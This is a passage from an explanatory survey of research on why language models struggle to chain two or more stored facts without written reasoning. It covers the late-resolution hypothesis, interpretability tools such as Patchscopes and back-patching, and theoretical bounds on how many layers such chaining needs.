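# Layer depth as a limit on multi-hop recall without written reasoning, and the fall in accuracy at three or more hops

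## What multi-hop recall without written reasoning is, and why it uses up layers

To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a language model needs two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. Each lookup of a fact is a hop, and a question that chains several lookups is a multi-hop question. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that the second lookup depends on. A model that can write out its reasoning can name Lennon first and then look up his wife. In latent recall, it has to give the final answer without writing any intermediate steps. Current models often manage two hops this way but rarely four. In *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), open models answered 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly, but 12% or less of questions with four or more hops, although they knew every fact involved.

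The example comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which proposed an explanation called the late-resolution hypothesis. A language model computes in a fixed series of layers, and it may identify Lennon so late in the series that the remaining layers cannot find his wife.

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without making both hops. Yang, Kassner and colleagues describe shortcuts that allow this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* The model may link the first and last entities directly because they occurred in the same training texts, or it may guess a common answer. The example question is open to the first shortcut, since many articles mention both Imagine and Yoko Ono.

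### The forward pass

The models in question are transformers, and Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give a plain description of how they run. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and never from later ones. A feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then reworks the vector at each position separately. Both sublayers add their output to what was there before, a step that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write as

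x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where x(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what attention adds and m(ℓ) is what the MLP adds. The running total is the residual stream of that position. At the top of the stack the model converts the last position's total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and takes its next token from there. One trip from bottom to top is a forward pass, and it yields one token. To produce another, the model appends the token to the text and runs again.

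A layer can therefore use only what lower layers have produced. Layer 20 can use a result that layer 12 computed at the same position or an earlier one, but not a result from layer 25. Written reasoning gets around this limit because once "John Lennon" is in the text, the next forward pass takes his name as input and can use every layer for the second hop.

Extra token positions do not add layers either. They let a model run more lookups in parallel, which helps only when the lookups are independent. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* ("CoT" is chain of thought, meaning written steps) compares chained questions with sums, such as an element's atomic number plus a person's age at death. Both lookups in a sum can happen in the same layers, and only the addition has to come later. The lookups in the Imagine question cannot overlap this way unless the model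 takes a shortcut, because it needs to identify a person before it can look up their spouse.

Designers fix the number of layers before training, and it grows far more slowly than the number of parameters as models get larger. The models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that Biran and colleagues studied have 32 layers. Llama 3 70B, with almost nine times the parameters of Llama 3 8B, has 80. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 64 layers for Qwen2.5-32B and 88 for Mistral Large, which has about 123 billion parameters. Newer models don't have many more. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists 64 for Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, and the layers Raschka (2026) lists for Kimi K3 in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* add up to 93. DeepSeek V3, a very large model, has only 61 by Raschka's count. If each hop uses up layers,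 a very large model has perhaps three times as many available as a small one.

### Tools for reading hidden vectors

Researchers can't tell what a model has worked out by a given layer just by looking at the numbers in its residual stream, so they need tools such as the logit lens. The logit lens takes the vector at an intermediate layer and applies the conversion that the model normally performs only after its last layer, which gives the word the model would produce if it stopped there. Lincroft and colleagues call this an approximation. Later layers may overwrite the top-ranked word, and information that the model uses in those layers may not rank high.

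Activation patching tests whether a model's output depends on a particular internal vector. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some of a model's internal vectors during one run with vectors saved from a run on a different input. For example, a researcher might save a vector from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and paste it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that vector carried enough information to determine the city.

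Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden vector into a separate prompt such as "Tell me facts about X", in place of X, and lets the model finish the text. The generated text then describes what the vector encodes. When they followed the last token of "Alexander the Great" through the layers, the earlier descriptions were of Great Britain and the Great Depression, and later ones were of Alexander. The model thus uses several layers to recognise a name before it looks up any fact about what the name refers to.

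The layers that run after the copying can add knowledge that the vector doesn't contain, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, so a good description shows only that the model can recover the information from the vector. For example, a vector that encodes only the song Imagine could lead the model to write "John Lennon" in the second prompt. This matters for late resolution because Patchscopes may show a bridge entity arriving earlier than it does.

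### How a model recalls one fact

Geva and colleagues traced how a model completes a sentence that needs a single fact, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). For each of two models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), they used about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly.

They first blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this happened at lower layers. So the last position receives information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

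The vector at the subject's last token accumulates information about the subject as it passes through the layers. Geva and colleagues projected this vector onto the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does, and looked at the 50 highest-ranked tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for Iron Man included Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 were words that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing the MLP updates across ten early layers lowered that share by about 88%, while removing attention updates lowered it by less than 30%. Most of the stored knowledge about the subject therefore comes from early MLP sublayers.

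The model still has to extract one attribute from this mixture. In 68.2% of the sentences, the answer was the top-ranked word in an update that some attention sublayer in GPT-2 added to the last position. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention selects it from among many others. Some attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention sublayer, encode particular subject–attribute links in their own weights, and most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45 of GPT-2's 48.

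The two phases also have to come in order. Feeding attention an early, unenriched vector for the subject cut the rate of successful extraction by up to half. So even a single hop takes two steps, with MLP layers enriching the subject before attention extracts the attribute. GPT-2 and GPT-J are small, old models. Geva and colleagues concede that vocabulary projections are unreliable in the lowest layers, but the drop after blanking the early MLPs is too large for that unreliability to explain.

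*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits the extraction step further, into separate contributions that are added together. Subject heads extract attributes of the subject, whether or not they answer the question. Relation heads attend to the relation and do not favour the subject's own attribute. Mixed heads attend to both the subject and the relation.

### Two lookups in a stack of 32 layers

In this example, a model with 32 layers is given the Imagine question, and "Imagine" is one token. Attention can't read later positions, so the vectors at "spouse" and "performer" contain nothing about the song. Any computation that depends on the song has to happen at "Imagine" and "is".

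At "Imagine", the lowest layers identify the token as a song title, and MLP sublayers add facts about the song stored in the weights, such as its year, its album, and its performer, John Lennon. The phrase "the performer of" helps select Lennon as the answer to the first hop. Somewhere in the middle layers, attention copies this answer to "is", where the relation "spouse of" has also arrived. The layers above that point must then repeat the process for Lennon by adding facts about him and selecting Yoko Ono, and they must also turn her into the next word.

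If the model kept GPT-2's proportions, the heads that extract attributes would lie at roughly layers 16 to 30. The first hop would then deliver Lennon with only 2 to 16 layers left, and the second hop would still have to enrich Lennon's vector before it could extract anything. Two-hop recall would therefore require the first hop to finish well ahead of this schedule. This is possible in principle, because the first hop does not have to produce an output word, and enrichment alone may place Lennon in the song's vector quite early. Three-hop recall would require the first two hops to both finish early.

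### Two versions of the hypothesis

In the layer-count version, the model has too few layers left, or, as Biran and colleagues write, it "runs out" of them. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning inside language models, reports that some multi-hop tasks need a minimum number of layers, and that in a shallower model the chain stops before reaching the answer.

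In the storage version, the model has layers left, but the next fact it needs is stored only in lower layers that the run has already passed. Each layer has its own weights, so the MLP at layer 22 cannot use what training stored at layer 6. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, explain why upper layers would lack the fact. To answer a question about a single fact, the model needs that fact in its lower layers. Training does not push the model to store a second copy higher up unless the fact has served as the second hop of some training example. To chain any two of its facts, a model would have to store each of them twice.

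Biran and colleagues suggest a possibility between these versions. The attention layers that move information to the final position are also at fixed depths, and they may act before the first hop has finished. The correct entity would then appear at "Imagine" too late for those layers to move it.

This account assumes that a model resolves the hops in order, with earlier hops in lower layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Layer-Order Inversion*. On their view, early layers recall a broad set of loosely relevant facts at several positions at once, and later attention layers select among them. The answer could then be present before the bridge entity is, and counting the layers left after the first hop would make less sense.

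### Rival explanations and what each predicts

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) attributes the failure to a representation mismatch between the two hops. The first hop ends with Lennon as an answer, and the second begins with Lennon as a subject. Training on separate facts never forces a model to represent Lennon the same way in both roles, so it can learn both facts with unrelated features and have no way to join them. Lin, Chen and Xu propose adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself. They suspect that ordinary pretraining already has part of this effect, since models learn to copy and restate text.

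Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, locate the mismatch in the upper layers. When a model learns a single fact, the lower layers already produce the answer, and the upper layers only have to convert it into output. The upper layers therefore never learn to combine an entity with a relation to find the answer, which the second hop requires.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, attribute failures of multi-hop recall to too little training on compositions. They argue that an entity that never appears in a composed statement during pretraining cannot take part in latent composition, and that adding parameters does not make up for the missing examples. They leave open whether long documents that happen to mention related facts together could provide such training. Their account overlaps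 with the storage version, in which the upper layers lack a fact because of missing training. The two accounts differ on remedies, most clearly on looped models, which pass their input through the same layers several times.

| Explanation | A deeper model | A looped model | A third hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count version | Handles longer chains | Gains from each extra pass | Needs another block of layers, and fails once they run out |
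| Storage version | Gains only if training puts the facts into the added layers | Gains, since every pass has the same facts available | Needs a third copy of the facts, higher up |
| Representation mismatch | Does not gain from depth itself | Does not gain from extra passes alone | Meets the same fault at a second handover |
| Too little training on compositions | Does not gain | Does not gain | Fails unless training covered chains of that length |

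Extra passes through the same layers should not help if a vector is in the wrong form, so a looped model can test the mismatch explanation. The test is sharper if the model was trained without a loop, because its training did not require the weights to align the two forms. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a model trains as a loop from the start, the same weights have to process both the original tokens and the results of the previous pass, which pushes the two into a common form. Success in such a model would therefore fit the storage version and the mismatch about equally well. Comparing a loop with the same number of fresh layers would help separate the layer-count version from the storage version. The layer-count version predicts that both help, whereas the storage version predicts that the loop helps more.

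The third hop is harder to interpret, because accuracy should fall with chain length on any of these accounts. If each handover succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of k hops succeeds with probability p^(k−1). A model that gets half of its two-hop questions right would then get a quarter right at three hops and an eighth at four, even if depth imposed no limit. Training coverage also falls quickly as chains get longer. In the artificial fact collections that Wang and colleagues built, every entity has 20 relations, which gives 20 single facts, 400 two-hop chains and 8,000 three-hop chains from each starting point. A steep decline by itself is therefore poor evidence for late resolution. A drop that is steeper than p^(k−1) and starts at longer chains in models with more layers would be much better evidence.

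## 2022 to 2024: the first measurements and the proposal that the second hop starts too late

### The compositionality gap

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press, Zhang and colleagues measured how often language models fail to combine facts they know. They asked models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects, and also tested each hop separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the proportion of examples in which a model gets both single hops right but the combined question wrong. For example, a model adds to the gap if it can name the performer of "Imagine" and John Lennon's wife, but answers incorrectly when asked who the wife of the performer of "Imagine" is.

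*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) reports that Press and colleagues found accuracy rose faster with model size on single-hop questions than on two-hop questions, so larger models did not have a smaller gap between the two. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* confirms the gap in newer models, with tests on Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek and GPT models. Besides facts about people, its tasks include adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and finding a word's opposite and giving it in Spanish.

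In 2024, Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public collection of training texts, for the first and last entities of each of the 2022 questions. For 85% of the questions, the two entities occur together in at least one document, so a model could have memorized the link between them. For some kinds of question, such as the capital of a celebrity's country, the share was 100%. Memorized links raise the two-hop score, so the true gap was probably wider than the measured one. Larger models presumably memorize more of these links, which should have narrowed their measured gap, but it did not narrow.

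### Testing each hop separately

The compositionality gap does not show which of the two hops fails. In February 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of each hop inside Meta's open LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, including "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens to the vector at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the probability of the first token of Wonder's name. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", so that the phrase no longer referred to Wonder. A prompt counted as a success if this probability was higher with the original wording than with the altered wording. Chance would give a success rate of 50%. At the best layer, the rate was 71% in the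 7B model and 78% in the 70B model when the song was changed, and 63% and 76% when the relation was changed.

For the second hop, they tested whether a stronger trace of Wonder brings the model's output closer to what it produces when the prompt names him. They calculated which small change to the hidden vector would raise Wonder's probability fastest, then checked whether that change would also move the output towards the one for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is again one half, and a model with random weights matched it. The trained models did only somewhat better, with 64% at 7B, 65% at 13B and 61% at 70B.

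The results by prompt type show the same pattern. When the song was changed, the first hop succeeded more than 80% of the time for 18 of the 52 types in the 7B model and 34 in the 70B model. The second hop passed 80% for 10 types in the 7B model and only 5 in the 70B model.

Yang and colleagues thought that the second hop's failure to improve with model size might indicate a basic limit of current architectures or of pretraining. The result is also weak evidence against the layer-count version of the late-resolution hypothesis. The 70B model has 80 layers and the 7B model has 32, so the second hop should have improved if it had only lacked layers. The evidence is weak because the method records the direction of an effect but not its size, so a change that barely moves the output counts as much as one that would correct a wrong answer. The method also examines one layer at a time, while Yang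 and colleagues expect the real computation to extend over several layers and tokens.

The logit lens also does not reliably show when the first hop finishes. In the 7B model, the changed-song test gave its clearest result at layer 31, the last layer, which would leave no layers for a second hop. Later work using Patchscopes detected the bridge entity in the same model at about layer 9 on average.

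### Two-hop questions without shortcuts

In November 2024 the same five researchers published SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions built to exclude shortcuts. In their example of a shortcut, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born can go straight from her to the United States without working out the bridge entity, 1984.

Yang and colleagues therefore kept a question only if its first and last entities never occur together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora. They also dropped questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing, and answers in which the model wrote out the intermediate step. They then scored 41 models, each on the questions for which it could recall both single facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4% correctly and GPT-4o 7.6%. GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it could write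 out its reasoning. On a parallel set of questions without these precautions, the models scored about three times as high on average.

The low averages mostly reflect one kind of question. In 6,975 of the 7,232 questions the bridge entity is a year, largely because the other kinds lost most of their questions to the rule about shared documents. Accuracy differs enormously between kinds:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
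|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |

A model has the same number of layers for both kinds of question, so depth alone cannot produce this difference. Late resolution could explain it only if models worked out years in much later layers than countries. Yang and colleagues applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B, an open model, and found the bridge entity in the hidden vectors more often when it was a country. So when the bridge entity is a year, the first hop often seems to leave no readable result, which is a different failure from finishing late. They suspect that training texts present facts about countries together, or already combined, more often than facts about years. That would favour the explanation that models get too little training on compositions. However, the country figures come from few questions, covering only a handful of relations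 such as national anthems and country codes.

The larger models were slightly more accurate. On questions where both models in a pair could be scored, GPT-4o was 6.7 percentage points ahead of the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was 2.4 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

A model can also compose facts whose first and last entities it has never seen together. Yang and colleagues tested 557 versions of OLMo 7B, a model with public training data, saved during training. The model learned both single facts for 110 suitable two-hop questions and answered 13 of those questions correctly at some point. In 12 of the 13 cases, it had learned the single facts first.

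### The route through the layers

Biran and colleagues proposed the late-resolution hypothesis in June 2024, five months before SOCRATES. To find the layers at which each hop takes place, they built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They ran the queries on six models: LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B, two open models made for research.

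They gave each model two shortened versions of every query to detect shortcuts. For the Imagine query these were "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model answered Yoko Ono to either one, they dropped the query for that model. Between 70,334 and 74,056 queries per model passed this filter. The second prompt tests for a direct link between the first and last entities, so Yang and colleagues were too harsh when they later objected that the filter overlooks such links. But the filter catches a link only if it is strong enough to produce the answer from the shortened prompt, and a weaker link could still help the model answer Yoko Ono to the full query.

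From the remaining queries they formed two sets for each model. In the correct set, with 172 to 656 queries, the model answered both the two-hop query and its first hop. In the failed set, with 202 to 595 queries, it answered each hop separately but not the two-hop query, so missing knowledge cannot explain these failures.

They first used Patchscopes to insert the vector from the subject's last token ("Imagine" in the example) into a second prompt made up of short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model generated three continuations for each placement of the vector, and a mention of John Lennon in any of them counted as a detection. They detected the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of queries, and the first detection was almost always in the lower layers.

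Next they looked for the transfer from "Imagine" to the last token of the prompt, "is". They stopped the last token from attending to the subject's last token over windows of seven layers and checked whether the output changed. They also searched the last token directly for the bridge entity, using Patchscopes and a projection onto the vocabulary. At least one method detected a transfer in 71% to 97% of queries, mostly in the middle layers.

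Finally, they applied Patchscopes to the last token and found the answer there in 71% to 86% of the correct queries, usually at about the middle layers. In a later layer, the predicted word became the top-ranked token in the output of some sublayer. For correct queries, this happened more often in MLP sublayers than in attention sublayers in every model. In LLaMA 2 7B it happened at layer 25 on average.

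The table gives the mean layer at which each stage first shows, for correct queries and then for failed ones.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at the subject | Transfer to the last token | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
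| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

In the correct queries, the three stages come in the expected order in all six models. In the failed queries of LLaMA 2 7B and both LLaMA 3 models, the transfer appears before the bridge entity does, by nine layers in LLaMA 3 70B. This is the best evidence in the study that timing matters, and it suggests that attention moves information out of the subject's position before the first hop has finished.

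The comparison is not quite even, though, because a blocked window counted for a correct query only if the model lost the right answer, while any change in the generated text was enough for a failed query. The looser rule will tend to detect the transfer at lower layers, so the scoring may be part of why transfer appears early in failed queries.

It is also unclear what moves to the last token. In three of the six models, Patchscopes first finds the answer at that token at a lower average layer than it finds the bridge entity (30.7 versus 35.2 in LLaMA 3 70B). The two averages cover different queries, since each includes only the cases where Patchscopes succeeded. Still, they fit poorly with a simple account in which the name Lennon moves to the last token, "is", and the upper layers then look up his wife.

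Patchscopes also found the correct answer at the last token in 33% to 65% of the queries that the model answered incorrectly. The model may have computed the answer and then lost it, in which case late resolution did not cause the failure. Alternatively, the layers that ran after Patchscopes copied the hidden state may have completed a second hop that the original run left unfinished, which would mean that these queries did need more layers.

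### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues tested their explanation by intervening in the failed queries. If the second hop fails because it starts too high in the stack, it should succeed when it can start lower down. Back-patching arranges this in four steps:

1. Run the query and save the vector at one token position after a chosen layer, the source layer.
2. Run the same query again from the bottom.
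3. At a lower layer, the target layer, overwrite the vector at the same position with the saved one.
4. Let the run continue to the top and generate the answer.

For example, the vector at "Imagine" might represent John Lennon by layer 12. Copying it to layer 5 lets layers 6 to 12, which hold much of the model's knowledge about people, process a vector that already represents him. The model's weights stay the same.

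Ghandeharioun and colleagues had tried a similar repair when they introduced Patchscopes. They tested Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, on 46 two-hop questions for which it could recall both facts, such as who is the CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script. They copied the vector from the end of the phrase about the company to the position just before that phrase, and accuracy rose from 19.57% to 50%. They had to know in advance where the question divides into its two hops. Back-patching does not require this when it copies the vector of the last token.

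Biran and colleagues applied back-patching once to the subject's last token and once to the prompt's last token. They counted a failed query as rescued if any pair of source and target layers led to the correct answer. A model with n layers has n(n−1)/2 such pairs, and the table's third column gives this number.

| Model | Layers | Possible pairs | Rescued at the subject | Rescued at the last token |
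|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 630 | 63% | 62% |

In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the subject worked best with low source layers, close to where Patchscopes first finds the bridge entity. Patches at the last token worked best when they moved a vector from the upper layers, after the answer has usually appeared, to a low layer. In the four LLaMA models, patching at the last token corrected more wrong answers than patching at the subject. Biran and colleagues took this as a hint that the last stages of two-hop recall fail more often than the first hop.

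*Back Attention* (2025) also traces many wrong two-hop answers to a late stage of the process, where the model extracts the attribute named by the relation and conflicting signals lower accuracy.

### How much the rescue rate shows

The rescue rate is an upper limit, because Biran and colleagues picked the successful pair after seeing which pairs gave the correct answer. A model in use would not have that information. They say that back-patching is not practical, because only some of the patches work for a given query, and that written reasoning would be far more effective.

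A search over hundreds of pairs can also succeed by luck. If a random disturbance of the vector had one chance in a thousand of producing the right answer, 496 independent tries would succeed at least once in 39% of queries, which is close to the rates for LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B. Real tries are not independent, because neighbouring pairs do almost the same thing, so luck would achieve less than this. The rates also do not closely follow the number of pairs. LLaMA 2 13B has more pairs than LLaMA 2 7B but fewer rescues, and Pythia 6.9B has the highest rate with only 496 pairs. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all the rescues, but the study did not measure its share.

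The paper also reports that back-patching kept 100% of the correct queries correct. This result means little because, under the same rule, a query counts as still correct if at least one pair of layers leaves its answer unharmed. Any fixed pair might damage many correct answers.

In a proper control, the researchers would choose one pair of layers on one set of queries, score it on another, and count how many correct answers became wrong with that pair. To measure how often the search succeeds by chance, they would repeat the full search with random noise, or with vectors from unrelated subjects, in place of the saved vector.

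Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Patching*, came close to the first of these controls. They fixed the source at layer 15 and the target at layer 8 in LLaMA 2 7B, and trained a small classifier to choose which token positions to patch. It chose almost all of them. Accuracy on 1,024 two-hop questions rose from 18.45% to 23.63%. The net gain is about 6% of the questions the model had failed, whereas the search by Biran and colleagues rescued over 40% of failed queries in the same model.

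The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Jan and colleagues did not restrict their questions to facts that the model knows. Many of the model's failures came from missing knowledge, which no patch can supply. Even with a step-by-step prompt, the model reached only 27.44%. The fixed patch closed more than half of the gap between answering at once and writing out the steps. Back-patching has a real effect even when the patch is not chosen in hindsight, but the effect is probably much smaller than the rescue rates suggest.

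Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, ran the noise control, though on a different task. They told Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that someone with a fishing rod sees a bank, inserted unrelated sentences, and asked whether the bank is a geographical feature. In their view, the model fails when the question tokens read the vector for "bank" before it encodes the right meaning. Back-patching that vector, with a search over layers for each question, clearly improved accuracy. Random noise with a similar search improved it only slightly. If the result carries over to two-hop queries, most of the rescues there are genuine.

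Ordinary back-patching lets other positions read the copied vector earlier, and it also passes that vector through the layers between target and source a second time. To separate these effects, Lepori and colleagues also tested a "frozen" version that wrote the saved vector into every layer between target and source, so other positions could read it early but no layer in that range could process it further. The frozen version worked about as well as ordinary back-patching, so on this task the gain came from having the finished vector earlier, and extra computation added little.

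Recalling a second fact may be different, because the lower layers would have to add facts about Lennon to the vector at "Imagine", and a frozen vector cannot receive them. If the frozen version worked as well on two-hop queries, the timing of the transfer would be the main problem. If only the ordinary version worked, the second hop would need either more processing or the facts stored in the lower layers. Back-patching alone cannot show which explanation is right, because copying a vector downward gives it more layers, access to low-layer facts and an earlier transfer at once. It therefore supports late resolution in general, without favouring the layer-count or the storage version.

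A rescue at the subject is some evidence against the representation mismatch, because it means that the lower layers can use a bridge entity the model has just worked out, without any conversion. Liu and colleagues interpret the rescues in yet another way, as restoring an early, loose recall of later facts in the chain.

*Back Attention* avoids hindsight by training an added component that lets lower layers read vectors from higher ones. It reports better accuracy in four pretrained models on five datasets, but some of the gain may come from what the component's new weights learned.

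### Whether the bridge entity is late, and whether depth helps

If late resolution causes the failures, the bridge entity should appear at a later layer in failed queries than in correct ones. Biran and colleagues report that it generally does. On average, it appears later in failed queries in four of their six models, by 3.0 layers in LLaMA 3 8B, 2.1 in LLaMA 3 70B, 1.3 in Pythia 12B and 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B. It appears slightly earlier in the other two, by 0.3 layers in LLaMA 2 13B and 0.5 in Pythia 6.9B.

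Differences this small are weak evidence in models with 32 or more layers. Pythia 6.9B is the clearest problem, because its bridge entity appears at layer 5 on average whether the query succeeds or fails, and it appears in slightly more of the failed queries (78% versus 75%). Yet this model has the highest rescue rate, so back-patching does not seem to be correcting a late first hop there. The fault could lie in the transfer or in the facts stored in the upper layers.

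The averages also leave out every query in which Patchscopes never found the bridge entity. In LLaMA 2 7B, it found the entity in 56% of correct queries but only 41% of failed ones. Some failures may therefore occur because the model never completes the first hop. Correct and failed queries also differ in content, and the study does not match them for how well known their entities are. The model could identify a famous singer earlier and also recall facts about that singer more easily, without the first causing the second.

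Extra layers did not make the bridge entity appear sooner. In correctly answered queries, it appeared at layer 8.9 of 32 in LLaMA 3 8B and at layer 27.1 of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B, which are similar relative depths (28% and 34%). With smaller increases in depth, from 32 to 40 layers in LLaMA 2 and from 32 to 36 in Pythia, the bridge entity moved down by about one layer or less.

The 70B model still has far more layers left after the first hop, about 53 compared with 23. Under the layer-count version, this should make its second hop much more reliable. The study does not report each model's overall accuracy on two-hop queries, so it cannot test that prediction. Yang and colleagues' flat second-hop results for LLaMA 2 suggest that the added layers help little, which is compatible with the storage version.

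### What they expected at three hops and more

Biran and colleagues tested only two-hop queries. They expected queries with three or more hops, and even some unrelated reasoning tasks, to involve similar mechanisms. They based this on other researchers' experiments, several of them on small models trained on artificial tasks, which had found step-by-step pathways. Yang and colleagues also stopped at two hops, because accuracy on their shortcut-free questions was already so low that another hop might have reduced it to zero.

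The timings from two-hop queries do not suggest that a third hop must run out of layers. In queries that LLaMA 3 8B answers correctly, the answer appears at layer 13.5, less than five layers after the bridge entity. MLP sublayers start to promote the output word at about layer 28, roughly 14 layers later. The corresponding gap in LLaMA 3 70B is 37 layers. If every further hop took as few layers as the second appears to take, both models would have room for a third and a fourth hop.

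Patchscopes may make these timings look earlier than they are. If it does not, something besides the number of layers must limit the chain, such as which layers store the facts or how early attention moves them. A strict sequence of hops may also be the wrong model for longer chains. Liu and colleagues found that at three and four hops, but not at two, the final answer often becomes readable at the last token no later than a bridge entity does at the subject. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer became readable before the first bridge entity did.

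## 2024 to 2026: how many layers the theorems require

The 2024 experiments could not settle whether two-hop recall fails for lack of layers. Theorists instead asked how few layers a transformer would need if its weights were chosen perfectly. They have proved lower bounds, which show that no transformer below a certain depth and width can answer every question of a given type. They have also proved constructions, which are explicit designs for transformers that do answer every such question, and so show how many layers are enough.

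In most of these results, the prompt lists the facts and the model has to chain them. In latent recall, the facts are in the model's weights, and only one of the lower bounds, from 2025, covers that case.

The proofs treat a transformer as a group of people who each hold part of the prompt. Each person can do unlimited computation alone, but they can send each other only a limited number of bits. The limit on communication is realistic, since only attention moves information between positions, and the width of the vectors limits how much it can move. But the proofs also let each MLP compute any function, which is unrealistic.

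### Two lookups in one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied prompts made of two lists and a question. One list gives the mother of each of n people ("the mother of John is Helen"), and the other gives the profession of each possible mother ("Helen is a doctor"). The question asks for the profession of John's mother. They proved that a single attention layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

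H(d+1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of attention heads, d is how many numbers each head passes on, and p is the number of bits in each number.

In the proof, Faye holds the list of professions, Grace holds the list of mothers, and Xavier holds the question and has to answer it. Faye and Grace may both know the question, but they cannot talk to each other, because information passed within a layer depends only on vectors from the layer below. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that, so she has to send Xavier enough to look up the profession of any of the n mothers.

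If there are also n possible professions, Faye's list could be any of n^n lists, and she needs n log₂ n bits to tell Xavier which one she has. If she sends fewer, two different lists produce the same message. The lists differ for at least one mother, and if the question is about her, Xavier gives the wrong answer for one of the two lists.

The other half of the proof counts the bits Faye can send through attention. Each head outputs a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another. Faye's positions contribute d numbers to the numerator and one to the denominator. With H heads and p bits per number, the total is H(d+1)p bits.

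Peng and colleagues also bounded the error rate. If the layer's capacity falls R bits short of n log₂ n, it answers a fraction of at least R/(3n log₂ n) of randomly chosen questions incorrectly. A layer with half the capacity it needs therefore answers at least one in six incorrectly. The order of the two lists makes no difference.

A second layer removes the obstacle, because the token for Xavier can receive Helen's name in the first layer and use it to look up information about her in the second. Peng and colleagues suspected that deeper transformers have a similar weakness, but this proof covers only one layer.

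### Eight hops in five layers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, showed that about log₂ k layers are enough for some k-hop tasks, rather than the roughly k layers one might expect.

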